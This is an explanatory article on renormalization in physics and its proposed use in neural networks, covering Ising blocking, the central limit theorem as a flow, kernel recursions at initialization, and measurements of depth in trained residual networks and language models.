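# Choosing the scale axis for renormalization in neural networks: depth, width, training time or data

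## What does renormalization do, and what makes a variable relevant?

Renormalization is a procedure from theoretical physics for describing one system at several levels of detail. In each step, physicists remove the finest detail from a description, re-express what is left in the old units, and compare the result with the description they started from. They repeat the step and track which parts of the description become more important and which become less important. The procedure explains why fluids and magnets follow the same laws near their critical points, even though they are very different at the scale of atoms. Kenneth Wilson received the 1982 Nobel prize in physics for turning it into a working method.

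For a magnet, the obvious ordering from fine to coarse is by distance. Neural networks have no such obvious ordering, and researchers have proposed at least four, based on network depth, layer width, training time and amount of data. The chosen ordering is called the scale axis, and it can determine whether a given variable grows or fades. One of the variables people would most like to follow is a network's learned objective, the goal that best explains its behaviour, including on inputs unlike its training data.

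### Blocks of spins

The standard illustration is the Ising model of a magnet, a lattice of spins that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins lower the energy by aligning, and heat disorders them. At a critical temperature the two effects balance, and patches of aligned spins appear at every size. Leo Kadanoff, who proposed the block version of renormalization in 1966, illustrates it in *Theories of Matter* (2010) with a square of 81 spins. He cuts the square into nine blocks of nine and replaces each block with one new spin that points in the block's average direction, so nine variables replace 81. The spacing between neighbours has tripled, so he also triples the unit of length, and the new lattice looks like a smaller copy of the old one.

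The model's behavior near its critical point depends on two numbers, the distance τ of the temperature from its critical value and the external magnetic field h. Kadanoff argued that blocking by a factor b multiplies each number by a power of b, so that τ′ = b^(y_τ) τ and h′ = b^(y_h) h. In two dimensions, the exact results of Lars Onsager and C. N. Yang fix the exponents at 1 and 15/8, so blocking by three multiplies τ by 3 and h by about 7.8. A magnet that starts with τ = 0.001 has τ of roughly 0.7 after six such blockings and no longer looks critical.

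*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for applying renormalization inside neural networks, divides the step into the same two operations. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but still predicts chosen observables, the quantities one intends to measure. Rescaling then puts the new description in a form comparable with the old one. The cutoff is the finest detail a description keeps, here the lattice spacing. Physicists call the fine-detail end of the axis the UV and the coarse end the IR, but authors writing about neural networks assign the two labels in conflicting ways.

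In general, a description contains a list of couplings, numbers that each set the strength of one term or interaction, and a step may switch on couplings that were zero at the start. The flow is how this list changes under repeated steps, and a fixed point is a list that the step leaves unchanged. *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (Kenna and Berche, 2024) shows that a small departure from a fixed point splits into independent directions, and the step multiplies each direction by its own factor. Blocking by b₁ and then by b₂ must equal blocking once by b₁b₂, so that factor has to be a power of b, and the departure g along a direction becomes b^y g. The departure is relevant if y is positive, because it grows, irrelevant if y is negative, because it shrinks, and marginal if y = 0, because it keeps its size to this order of approximation.

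This accounts for universality, in which systems with different fine detail show the same large-scale behaviour. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim compared seven fluids near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable and fitted all seven with a single power law with exponent 1/3. Calculations on three-dimensional Ising lattices later gave exponents that roughly agreed with experiments on both liquids and magnets. On the renormalization account, irrelevant couplings describe the chemistry of a particular fluid. Blocking shrinks these couplings, so the fluids and the magnets approach the same fixed point, which has a few relevant directions.

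### A worked example: adding random variables

Few flows allow a complete calculation by hand. One that does is the central limit theorem, the statement that sums of many independent random quantities follow a bell curve. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, casts the theorem as a renormalization map. Take two independent copies X₁ and X₂ of a random variable and replace them by

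X′ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2.

The addition is the coarse-graining, since one variable now stands for two. The division by √2 is the rescaling. If p is the probability density of X, the density of X′ is

p′(x) = √2 ∫ p(√2x − y) p(y) dy,

and the theorem is a claim about what happens when one applies this map again and again.

The convenient couplings here are the cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, which are the coefficients in the expansion of log E[e^(jX)] in powers of j (the n-th coefficient times n!). The first is the mean and the second the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth compares the weight of the tails with that of a Gaussian, for which every cumulant beyond the second is zero. Two facts give the flow. Because X₁ and X₂ are independent, E[e^(j(X₁+X₂))] is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and so each cumulant doubles. Dividing a variable by √2 divides its n-th cumulant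 by 2^(n/2). Together,

κₙ′ = 2^(1−n/2) κₙ.

Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, state this rule for every order. In the notation of the previous paragraphs, b is 2, the number of copies combined at each step, and y is 1 − n/2. The table applies the rule to two very different starting distributions, an exponential waiting time with mean 1 and a fair coin with values +1 and −1. Ten steps combine 1,024 copies.

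| Cumulant | Factor per step | Exponential, start | Exponential, after 10 steps | Coin, start | Coin, after 10 steps | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | √2 | 1 | 32 | 0 | 0 | relevant |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | marginal |
| Third | 1/√2 | 2 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |
| Fourth | 1/2 | 6 | 0.006 | −2 | −0.002 | irrelevant |

The two columns have become nearly the same except for the mean. Every Gaussian with zero mean is a fixed point. Because the variance is marginal, these fixed points form a line, and the starting variance determines where on it the flow ends. A variable reaches this line only if its mean is exactly zero, just as a magnet stays critical under blocking only if it is at exactly its critical temperature. Jona-Lasinio subtracts the mean in advance to meet the zero-mean condition.

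A variable's relevance determines how precisely it must be measured to predict the result. After twenty steps, which combine about a million copies, an initial error in the mean of one thousandth of a standard deviation has grown to a full standard deviation. An initial error of 1 in the third cumulant, which is very large, has shrunk to one thousandth. Predicting the result therefore requires a precise measurement of the mean but only a rough estimate of the third cumulant.

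This example is easier than most because the cumulant rule is exact at any distance from the fixed point and no cumulant influences another. Jona-Lasinio also works out the more usual calculation, writing the density as a Gaussian times 1 + ηh(x), with η small, and keeping only terms linear in η. The independent directions are then the Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of rising degree, and the k-th is multiplied by 2^(1−k/2). These factors agree with the exact ones, but the linear calculation is valid only near the fixed point, which is the only region one can analyse in most systems.

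### Changing the rescaling, the rule or the interactions

Dividing the sum by 2 instead of √2 changes the factor for the n-th cumulant to 2^(1−n). The mean is then marginal and the variance is irrelevant, and the flow ends in a spike at the mean, which is the law of large numbers. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) treats the divisor as a free parameter and shows that √2 is the value that leaves a finite variance unchanged. The random variable is the same in both calculations, so the change in classification comes only from the divisor. Ratios without units scale the same way with either divisor. For example, the mean divided by the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 per step in both cases.

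Variables with infinite variance need yet other divisors, and Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, derives their limits, the Lévy stable distributions, by the same kind of argument. He also replaces the sum with the maximum. Independent variables then flow to one of three limits, Gumbel, Weibull or Fréchet, depending on the tail of the starting distribution. An exponential variable goes to the Gumbel limit and a uniform variable to the Weibull. Under addition, both go to a Gaussian once centred, and the difference between their tails disappears. Whether a detail is relevant therefore depends on how the variables are coarse-grained.

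Correlation between the variables can also change whether a coupling is relevant. Jona-Lasinio studies a hierarchical model in which spins interact in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on. A constant c between 1 and 2 sets how strongly the spins in large groups interact. At the critical temperature, the fluctuations of a block grow too fast for division by √2, so each step has to divide by 2/√c instead. The Gaussian is still a fixed point, and near it a small quartic term in the exponent of the distribution is multiplied by 2/c² at each step. For c = 1.6 this factor is 0.78, so the term fades. For c = 1.3 it is 1.18, so the term grows and the flow moves from the Gaussian to a different fixed point, whose density is roughly exp(−r*x²/2 − u*x⁴/4). The quartic term changes from growing to fading at c = √2. Here c is a control parameter, set from outside, that selects the regime, and renormalization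 does not remove detail along it.

### Irrelevant couplings that still matter

One can usually drop irrelevant couplings. The exceptions, called dangerously irrelevant couplings, shrink under the flow, but setting them to zero changes the large-scale behaviour.

The textbook case is a magnet in more than four dimensions. Ignoring fluctuations, the energy of a magnetisation m is (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with r negative below the critical temperature. Near the Gaussian fixed point, the quartic coupling flows as u → b^(4−d) u in d dimensions, so in five dimensions it halves with every doubling of length and falls to about a thousandth of its initial value after ten doublings. But the magnetisation that minimises the energy is m = √(−r/u), which grows by a factor of about 32 when u falls by a factor of a thousand. At u = 0 there is no minimum, because the energy drops without limit as m grows. Discarding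 u also gives the wrong exponent. In Kenna and Berche's formulas for five dimensions, the magnetisation vanishes at the critical point as τ^(3/4) if u is dropped and as τ^(1/2), the correct answer, if u is kept.

The susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnet responds to a small field, does not depend on u in an infinite system. It is 1/r above the critical temperature and −1/(2r) below it, so u is dangerous there for the magnetisation but not for the susceptibility. Kenna and Berche find that the susceptibility does depend on u on a finite lattice with periodic boundaries at the critical temperature, where it equals √(2/(3u)) times the side length to the power d/2. Simulations have confirmed the exponent d/2 many times, rather than the exponent 2 that the naive argument predicts.

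Michael Fisher introduced this idea to reconcile renormalization with older results for high dimensions. *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension* (2022) recounts that he thought the phenomenon uncommon but not truly exceptional. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* points out that it can arise in this form, with the free energy blowing up as u goes to zero, only in models whose energy is unbounded. The energy is unbounded here because m can take any value. The blow-up cannot occur when interactions are absolutely summable.

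Calling a variable "relevant" is therefore incomplete without specifying an axis, a fixed point and an observable. The axis includes the rule for combining and rescaling. The fixed point matters because the quartic term behaves differently around different ones, and the observable is needed to tell whether a fading coupling is safe to drop. Greenspan and colleagues make the same point for networks, where a feature may be relevant for one class of behaviours and irrelevant for another. A claim that a learned objective is relevant also needs to specify all three.

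### Depth, width, training steps and data

The simplest neural network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The number of layers is the depth L, and the number of units in a layer is the width N. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which start out random and are adjusted over t training steps. Each step computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the error on the training data, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error, by a distance proportional to the learning rate η. The dataset size P is the number of training examples.

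The table of cumulants does not carry over unchanged to network layers, because the activation mixes the orders of cumulant that the weighted sum passes along separately. Ashworth and colleagues used the map (X₁ + X₂)/√2 as a training target for tiny networks because its correct behaviour is known. A single linear unit with both weights at 1/√2 reproduces it exactly. They then used a network with two hidden units, weights symmetric between the inputs, and the slightly curved activation z + αz². To transform the mean correctly, the weights must make one expression equal to √2 and α times a multiple of its square equal to zero. No weights do both, so such a network can only learn an approximation.

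Width has the closest tie to the worked example. Consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x),

where σ is the activation and the weights vⱼ and wⱼ are independent random numbers with mean zero. The output is a sum of N independent terms over √N, so its n-th cumulant is proportional to N^(1−n/2). The variance does not depend on the width, and the fourth cumulant falls as 1/N. In the limit of infinite width the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, over the random choice of weights. This is the Gaussian process limit, and the factor 1/√N is what "standard scaling" refers to.

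Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, checked how three classes of single-layer networks approach the limit, and described finite networks as Gaussian processes with corrections of order 1/N. They cite proofs by Greg Yang that extend the limit to any standard architecture, including convolutions and the attention layers of language models. These proofs concern networks with random weights, and only suitable kinds of training preserve the Gaussian property.

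With mean zero, a Gaussian process has one ingredient, its kernel K(x, x′), which is the average of f(x)f(x′) over the random weights. It gives the similarity that the network assigns to two inputs before it has seen any data. A kernel has modes, functions ψₖ that it only multiplies by a number:

∫ K(x, x′) ψₖ(x′) p(x′) dx′ = λₖ ψₖ(x),

with p now the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs lie on a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the modes are sine and cosine waves, and for a smooth kernel the slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues λₖ. That resembles Wilson's own version of coarse-graining, which removes the most rapidly varying waves first.

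Two kernels dominate the literature. The eigenvalues of the neural network Gaussian process kernel, just defined, give the variance of a random network along each mode. The neural tangent kernel measures how far a training step on one input moves the output at another, and its eigenvalues set the speed of learning. In the infinite-width limit this kernel stays constant during training, and for squared error the remaining error along mode k falls roughly as e^(−ηλₖt), so a mode with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Greenspan and colleagues treat an eigenvalue as a first measure of relevance, and dropping all the modes below some eigenvalue as a choice of cutoff. But a constant kernel has a constant set of modes, so the limit leaves out how networks of realistic width can reshape their kernels as they learn.

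### Four tests for a scale axis

A quantity that one can turn up and down does not become a scale axis by that alone. The physics suggests four requirements.

1. Each step removes something identifiable. Blocking discards the way nine spins differ from their average, and adding two copies discards their difference, (X₁ − X₂)/√2. A proposal for networks should be able to name the units, modes or examples that are gone after a step and say how their effect enters the description that remains. Greenspan and colleagues think width and dataset size fail on this ground and class them as control parameters, against the authors who use them as axes.

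2. A rescaling makes successive descriptions comparable. For the lattice it is a change in the unit of length, and for sums it is the divisor that holds the variance still. Quantities in a network have no units, and Greenspan and colleagues concede that the principle for rescaling them is currently unknown. This is more than untidiness, since the choice between √2 and 2 was enough to turn the variance from marginal to irrelevant. Until somebody finds a principle, ratios such as the mean over the standard deviation are safer to track than raw magnitudes.

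3. The chosen observables survive the step. Kenna and Berche require the partition function, from which all the thermodynamic averages follow, to stay exactly the same. Greenspan and colleagues ask for less: a named observable, perhaps a score on a task or the rate of some behaviour, and a stated tolerance for error. Preservation can conflict with simplicity. If one thins out the spins of a two-dimensional Ising lattice in the naive way, the description stays exact but acquires interactions between distant spins, and cutting those interactions back restores the simplicity at the cost of the exactness.

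4. There is a fixed point, or at least a region in which one can measure growth and decay. Physics itself gives no general guarantee here. *The Block Spin Renormalization Group Approach and Two-Dimensional Quantum Gravity* notes that a given system allows many renormalization maps and that not all of them lead to a nontrivial fixed point. For networks, Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why fixed points should exist, though they regard local growth and decay as a useful heuristic without one. In practice that means applying several steps, recording the ratio between successive values of a coupling, and checking that the ratio stays on one side of 1. It also means deciding when to stop. They expect that coarse-graining a network indefinitely would reduce it to meaningless noise, and so they end the flow at the scale where they measure the behaviour of interest.

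## What happens if layer depth is the scale?

Depth is probably the most intuitive of the four candidates. In a network that classifies images, units near the input tend to respond to edges and units near the output to whole objects, so the description seems to get coarser with each layer. On this axis, the input is the fine-detail end (the UV), the output is the coarse end (the IR), and each layer is one step. Some researchers track how a probability distribution over spins changes from step to step, others track a kernel, and the most recent work tracks the numbers that a single input produces inside a trained network.

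### Stacked Boltzmann machines

The best-known early version comes from Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*. They worked with restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of network that models a probability distribution. Such a machine has visible spins v, which hold the data, and hidden spins h, and it assigns each joint configuration a probability proportional to e^(−E), with

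E(v, h) = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ + Σⱼ dⱼhⱼ + Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ.

Training adjusts c, d and w to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the data and that of the visible spins, summed over the hidden ones. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The training uses no labels, so it is unsupervised. To build a deep network, one trains a first machine, uses its hidden spins as data for a second, and repeats this for each further layer.

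Kadanoff's variational renormalization has a similar layout. The original spins have energy H(v), so their probabilities are proportional to e^(−H(v)). One couples them to a smaller set of block spins through an adjustable function T(v, h) and then sums over the original spins:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v, h) − H(v)).

H′ is the energy of the coarser description. In practice, physicists choose T to keep the free energy, −log Σ e^(−H), as close as possible to its old value. The step is exact if Σ_h e^(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v.

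The mapping is a single substitution, T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). Putting it into the formula above cancels H and leaves Σ_v e^(−E(v, h)), which is the machine's distribution over its hidden spins, up to normalization. The hidden spins therefore follow the same distribution as the block spins. The exactness condition becomes e^(H(v)) Σ_h e^(−E(v, h)) = 1, which holds, up to normalization, when the machine reproduces the data distribution perfectly. Real machines do not, and the two methods then approximate differently because renormalization minimizes a free-energy difference and training the machine minimizes a divergence.

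The condition can hold exactly even when the hidden spins carry no information about the data. Mehta and Schwab note that the substitution does not depend on the form of E and works for any Boltzmann machine. For example, if a machine has m hidden spins and the energy E(v, h) = H(v) + m log 2, then T is the constant −m log 2 and the sum over the 2^m hidden configurations is 1. This satisfies the condition, but the hidden spins are coin flips, independent of the data. Whether a trained machine keeps the large-scale features therefore has to be checked by experiment.

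The first of Mehta and Schwab's two examples is a chain of spins with coupling J between neighbours. Summing over every second spin gives a new coupling J′, where tanh J′ = (tanh J)². From J = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 in four steps, towards the fixed point J = 0. They construct a network by hand with weights that follow this sequence. They consider it an important shortcoming that half of the visible spins do not couple to the hidden layer.

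The second example trains a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins on samples of a 40 × 40 Ising lattice. The samples were generated at J = 0.408, slightly on the disordered side of the critical value of about 0.441. The architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours, but after training each hidden spin was coupled to a compact patch of the lattice. Patches within a layer were roughly the same size, and they grew from layer to layer. The network could roughly reconstruct the large features of a sample from the 25 top spins, a 64-fold compression.

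This is suggestive, but the training included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and Mehta and Schwab set its strength to rule out all-to-all coupling. The most strongly correlated spins on a lattice are neighbours, so limiting connections already favours patches of neighbouring spins. Mehta and Schwab also did not extract the couplings of successive hidden layers in two dimensions, so there is no measured flow or exponent to compare with Kadanoff's.

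### What should a layer keep?

Two years later, Henry Lin and Max Tegmark objected to the mapping. Their narrower point was a counterexample, a transformation that preserves the free energy but fails to reproduce the original distribution. In *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, Schwab and Mehta (2016) agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough and said they had never claimed it was. Their condition, Σ_h e^T = 1, is stronger. It guarantees that the free energy is preserved, but a transformation can preserve the free energy without meeting the condition, as the counterexample does. They also conceded that an equation in their original paper had wrongly presented the two as equivalent, which may have caused the misunderstanding.

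That settles the counterexample in Mehta and Schwab's favour, but their reply explicitly sets aside the other criticisms. In the final version of *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick make the broader criticism that renormalization has little to do with unsupervised pattern-finding. A physicist who coarse-grains has already decided which quantities to predict, usually large-scale ones, and treats the rest as noise. If the question is whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, the temperature is nearly all one needs to know about the positions and momenta of its roughly 10²³ particles. In machine-learning terms, this is supervised learning, where a label determines what counts as a feature.

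Their worked example is a family of random images x(r) with the energy

H = ∫ [y₀x² + y₁(∇x)² + y₂(∇²x)² + …] d²r,

where the parameters yᵢ distinguish one class of image from another. Averaging over blocks of b × b pixels changes the parameters to yᵢ′ = b^(2−2i) yᵢ. With b = 4, y₀ grows by a factor of 16, y₁ stays the same and y₂ shrinks by a factor of 16. (Lin and colleagues call both y₀ and y₁ relevant, although y₁ is marginal under the definition used here.) Suppose, though, that two classes differ only in y₂, the term most sensitive to fine texture. Blocking would then erase the one parameter that a classifier needs. A network trained to tell these classes apart has to do something other than block averaging, and "irrelevant" in the physicist's sense would be the wrong word for what it keeps.

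The disagreement is smaller than it appears in the exchange. Mehta and Schwab had already remarked that in a supervised setting the problem determines what is relevant, and had restricted their claim to the unsupervised case. But the objection still applies to most networks of current interest, because they have a prediction target. The objection is that layers, like any coarse-graining step, must preserve named observables.

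De Mello Koch and colleagues tested the unsupervised claim numerically in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019). They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on Ising samples and compared it with an ordinary renormalization step, such as averaging over 2 × 2 blocks. They measured the correlation between hidden and visible units, since a block spin should correlate with the spins in its own block and progressively less with distant ones. The trained machines showed patterns of this kind but also differed from true renormalization in important ways. Because the comparison mainly concerns one layer and one step, it supports the idea that a layer can coarse-grain but does not show whether a stack of layers produces a flow, with couplings that grow or shrink at steady rates.

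### The kernel flow at initialization

Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), a book based on research with Boris Hanin, follow a different object through the layers. They take an ordinary feedforward network with random weights and ask how the distribution of its values changes with depth. Let zᵢ be the value of unit i in layer l before the activation σ. The next layer computes

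zᵢ^(l+1) = βᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ σ(zⱼ^(l)),

where the constants βᵢ are Gaussian with variance C_b and the weights Wᵢⱼ are Gaussian with variance C_W/N.

If one holds layer l fixed, every value in layer l + 1 is a sum of Gaussian terms and so is itself Gaussian. Its covariance between two inputs x and x′ is

Ĝ(x, x′) = C_b + (C_W/N) Σⱼ σ(zⱼ(x)) σ(zⱼ(x′)).

At infinite width the average over units turns into an expectation, and the covariance stops fluctuating. This gives the kernel recursion

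K^(l+1)(x, x′) = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(z)σ(z′)⟩,

where z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with the covariances of layer l. One step eliminates all the weights and values of a layer, whose only remaining trace is the kernel. The kernel entries act as couplings, and C_b and C_W are control parameters.

To see whether the flow preserves differences between inputs, suppose that the variance has settled at a fixed value K* and that two inputs have nearly equal values z and z′. The random constants cancel in the difference, so the mean squared difference D becomes

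D′ = C_W ⟨(σ(z) − σ(z′))²⟩ ≈ C_W ⟨σ̇(z)²⟩ D = χD,

where σ̇ is the slope of the activation. If χ is below 1 the network is in the ordered phase. With χ = 0.9, fifty layers shrink D to about half a percent of its starting value, and a deep network gives almost the same output for every input. If χ is above 1 the network is in the chaotic phase. With χ = 1.1, fifty layers multiply a tiny D by more than 100, and nearly identical inputs end up far apart. A critical line, χ = 1, separates the two phases in the plane of C_W and C_b. For the S-shaped activation tanh, the line starts at C_W = 1 and C_b = 0 and moves to larger C_W as C_b increases. For ReLU, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, the variance also stays constant only at the single point C_W = 2 and C_b = 0.

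So the difference between two similar inputs is irrelevant in the ordered phase, relevant in the chaotic phase and marginal on the critical line. This proposal does well on the four tests. It specifies what a step removes, uses C_W to keep successive layers comparable, preserves the output distribution, and has fixed points with computable growth rates. However, it removes the identity of particular weights and units. At criticality the network is supposed to preserve the distinctions between inputs all the way through, which is nearly the opposite of blurring an image.

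### Why finite-width corrections grow

At finite width the average over N units is not exactly its expectation, so the covariance Ĝ is itself random. Consider a single input, write K for its average variance, and let V be the variance of Ĝ. A layer inherits the fluctuations of the layer before and adds some of its own. To leading order in 1/N,

V^(l+1) = (C_W d⟨σ²⟩/dK)² V^(l) + (C_W²/N)(⟨σ⁴⟩ − ⟨σ²⟩²).

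V also measures the departure from the Gaussian process limit. If a variable is Gaussian with a random variance Ĝ, its fourth moment is three times the average of Ĝ², so its fourth cumulant is 3V. In physics terms, this cumulant corresponds to a quartic coupling. Researchers who use width as the axis apply a separate flow to this coupling, with a cutoff on the inputs.

The simplest case is linear, with σ(z) = z, C_W = 1 and C_b = 0. The first factor is then 1 and the second term is 2K²/N, so each layer adds the same amount and V/K² is about 2L/N after L layers. The same recursion gives the other two rows of the table.

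| Activation | C_W, C_b | Variance K at layer l | V/K² after L layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, 0 | constant | 2L/N |
| ReLU | 2, 0 | constant | 5L/N |
| Tanh | 1, 0 | about 1/(2l) | about 2L/(3N) |

For a ReLU network with 1,000 units per layer, V/K² is about 0.05 after ten layers and 0.5 after a hundred. Once the depth L is comparable to the width N, the corrections are as large as the leading term and the expansion in 1/N no longer works. Depth makes a random network less Gaussian and width makes it more so, so the ratio L/N determines how far the network is from Gaussian.

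Finite-width corrections are called relevant along depth because of this growth, though the term fits only loosely. For linear and ReLU units, each layer multiplies the inherited part of V/K² by exactly 1, which makes it marginal, and the growth comes from the new 1/N that each layer adds. The tanh row also shows why the choice of rescaling matters. For tanh, V itself falls with depth, roughly as 1/(6lN), while V/K² grows, so someone who tracked the raw fourth cumulant V would classify the correction as irrelevant.

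Whether the variance of Ĝ grows with depth also depends on the architecture. In a residual network, which is the design current language models use, each block adds its output to its input, so h becomes h + f(h). Dividing the output of each random block by √L is a common way to keep the total finite. Each block then adds a term of order 1/(LN) to the variance of Ĝ, and all L blocks together add only about 1/N, so the variance no longer grows with depth.

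All of this describes networks at initialization. The averages are over independent random weights, which training replaces with one set of weights that depend on each other and on the data. Roberts and Yaida also use the ratio L/N in their theory of trained networks, where it determines how far the network departs from a model with a fixed kernel. But a network with random weights has no learned objective, so the growth of V/K² cannot by itself show whether such an objective is relevant or irrelevant.

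### Trained residual networks

Two preprints from 2026 report attempts to measure a depth flow after training. In the earlier one, *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) criticize previous work on transformers, the architecture of current language models, for treating renormalization as a metaphor without measuring anything. They study a small residual network with six blocks of width 64 and no attention, so it processes each position in a sequence separately. The data are sequences of 64 tokens from an alphabet of 16, in which each token depends only on the one before. Correlations fade over about 1.2 steps in one data source and about 6.7 steps in the other. They blank out 15% of the positions and train the network to predict the missing tokens.

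This scheme treats each block as one coarse-graining step and tracks two summary statistics instead of couplings. The first, effective rank, measures how many directions the internal vectors occupy. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where the pᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of vectors divided by their sum. It is 1 when all the vectors lie along one line and 64 when they spread evenly over 64 directions. The second, kernel drift, measures how much the pattern of similarities between tokens changes across a block, and is zero when nothing changes. A run of blocks with almost no drift counts as a fixed point.

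For the short-memory source, the effective rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the output, a factor of 8.4. For the long-memory source, it did not fall. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards the directions irrelevant to prediction and keeps the relevant ones. In the long-memory network, the drift was 0.560 in the second block and 0.383 in the sixth, but at most 0.004 in the three blocks between them. They infer that the stack contains the outcome of a renormalization flow, a fixed point with one abrupt step in and another out, but does not carry out the flow itself.

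The measurements do not support the conclusion about relevance. Without attention, no information from the surrounding tokens can reach a blanked position, so the best possible prediction is the overall frequency of each token. Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge this. The long-memory network therefore preserves directions it cannot use. The loss also covers only the blanked positions, which enter the network as zeros, while the rank measurements use visible tokens. Training therefore never scores how the network handles the vectors whose rank is measured, and any collapse in their rank is a by-product.

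The contrast between the two sources also looks fragile. In their second preprint, *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained the same kind of stack with the same stated settings. This time the rank collapsed for both sources, by a factor of 8.1 for the short-memory source and 7.1 for the long-memory one.

### Attention as a perturbation

The second preprint adds attention, which lets each position take in a weighted average of information from the others. Haggi-Mani and Rish treat the stack without attention as the reference system and ask whether attention is a relevant perturbation of it. A fixed point is now a vector x* that a block leaves unchanged, so f(x*) = 0. Each block multiplies a small departure from x* along the k-th independent direction by 1 + νₖ, so the direction is relevant if |1 + νₖ| is above 1. Haggi-Mani and Rish also derive how far attention should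 move the fixed point, and the predicted shift becomes very large when some νₖ is close to zero.

The table gives their effective ranks, together with the final loss relative to the best that a network can achieve without context.

| Network and source | Rank at input | After block 1 | After block 3 | After block 6 | Loss relative to no-context optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention, short memory | 15.4 | 14.8 | 4.7 | 1.9 | −0.004 |
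| Attention, short memory | 15.5 | 20.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 | −0.002 |
| No attention, long memory | 12.7 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 | +0.017 |
| Attention, long memory | 12.9 | 25.4 | 26.8 | 24.0 | −0.195 |

With the short memory, attention doesn't change the loss, so Haggi-Mani and Rish classify it as irrelevant. With the long memory, it lowers the loss substantially and the rank stays high, so they classify it as relevant. Most of the effect comes from the first block. Disabling attention there moved the network's internal geometry 0.119 closer to that of the attention-free stack on their similarity scale, compared with at most 0.027 for any other block.

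The result that attention helps when context is informative is solid, if unsurprising, but the renormalization reading of it is much weaker. The paper never measures the numbers νₖ that define relevance. Its closest test was to disturb an input slightly and follow the disturbance through the blocks. Every disturbance with a reported decay length shrank with depth, including those in the long-memory transformer, and the paper excludes the cases that rose at first. The decay also didn't follow the predicted order. The slowest pattern in the data lasted 6.8 blocks, but a much faster one lasted 6.6. The geometric evidence fits the reading poorly too. By the similarity score, attention changed the internal geometry more in the "irrelevant" case (0.10, where 1 means identical) than in the "relevant" one (0.34). The paper explains the 0.10 by saying that two networks can hold the same information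 in unrelated forms, which is reasonable, but then the classification depends entirely on the loss.

The framework is incomplete when judged by the four tests. A falling rank could count as removed detail, but in the only case labelled relevant, the rank doubles in the first block and stays high. The framework has no rule for rescaling the vectors between blocks. Its observable is the final loss, which is not tracked from one description to the next. The formula used for the fixed point, (1 + νₖ)^n, assumes that the same block acts n times, but each block here has its own weights. Low kernel drift does not establish a fixed point either, because the drift score ignores rotations and overall changes of size, so vectors can keep moving while the score stays at zero.

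Haggi-Mani and Rish say that their trajectory runs through the space of representations, not the space of couplings, and that they do not claim universality. When different inputs converge on one vector, that shows the vector is stable. Universality would require differently trained networks to share the same fixed point and growth rates, and nobody has shown that for depth.

### Do the middle layers remove anything?

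These experiments used toy networks. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) examined real language models, and their findings are a problem for using depth as the scale axis. They distinguish three ways a model might use its layers. Each layer could build more abstract features from those below, as most discussions of renormalization assume. The layers could instead move the representation along a smooth path in small steps. Or they could act as an ensemble, in which many layers make roughly the same correction and their errors partly cancel.

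Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer rotates a token's internal vector. In Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers rotate it by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers rotate it by much smaller angles that are similar to one another. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The exceptions stopped changing early, and those the researchers inspected were the first tokens of documents. They also compared models of different depths and found that the average rotation per middle layer shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. A deeper model therefore divides a similar total change into smaller pieces. If layers built up features in sequence, it should instead repeat the early layers of a shallower model and then add new ones. Successive updates point in nearly unrelated directions, which is evidence against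 the vector following a smooth path through the layers.

The loss provides a second line of evidence. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models and found that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls as L to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging predicts an exponent of −1. If each of L layers contributes an independent error of size 1/L, the errors add up to about 1/√L, and since the loss is quadratic near its minimum, it falls as 1/L. A well-trained network that follows a smooth path should reach −3. In small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-layer teacher, the team found exponents near −1 when the teacher's layers were independent and as steep as −3 when they were identical. An undertrained smooth network can also give −1, and the team does not claim to have ruled out every other mechanism.

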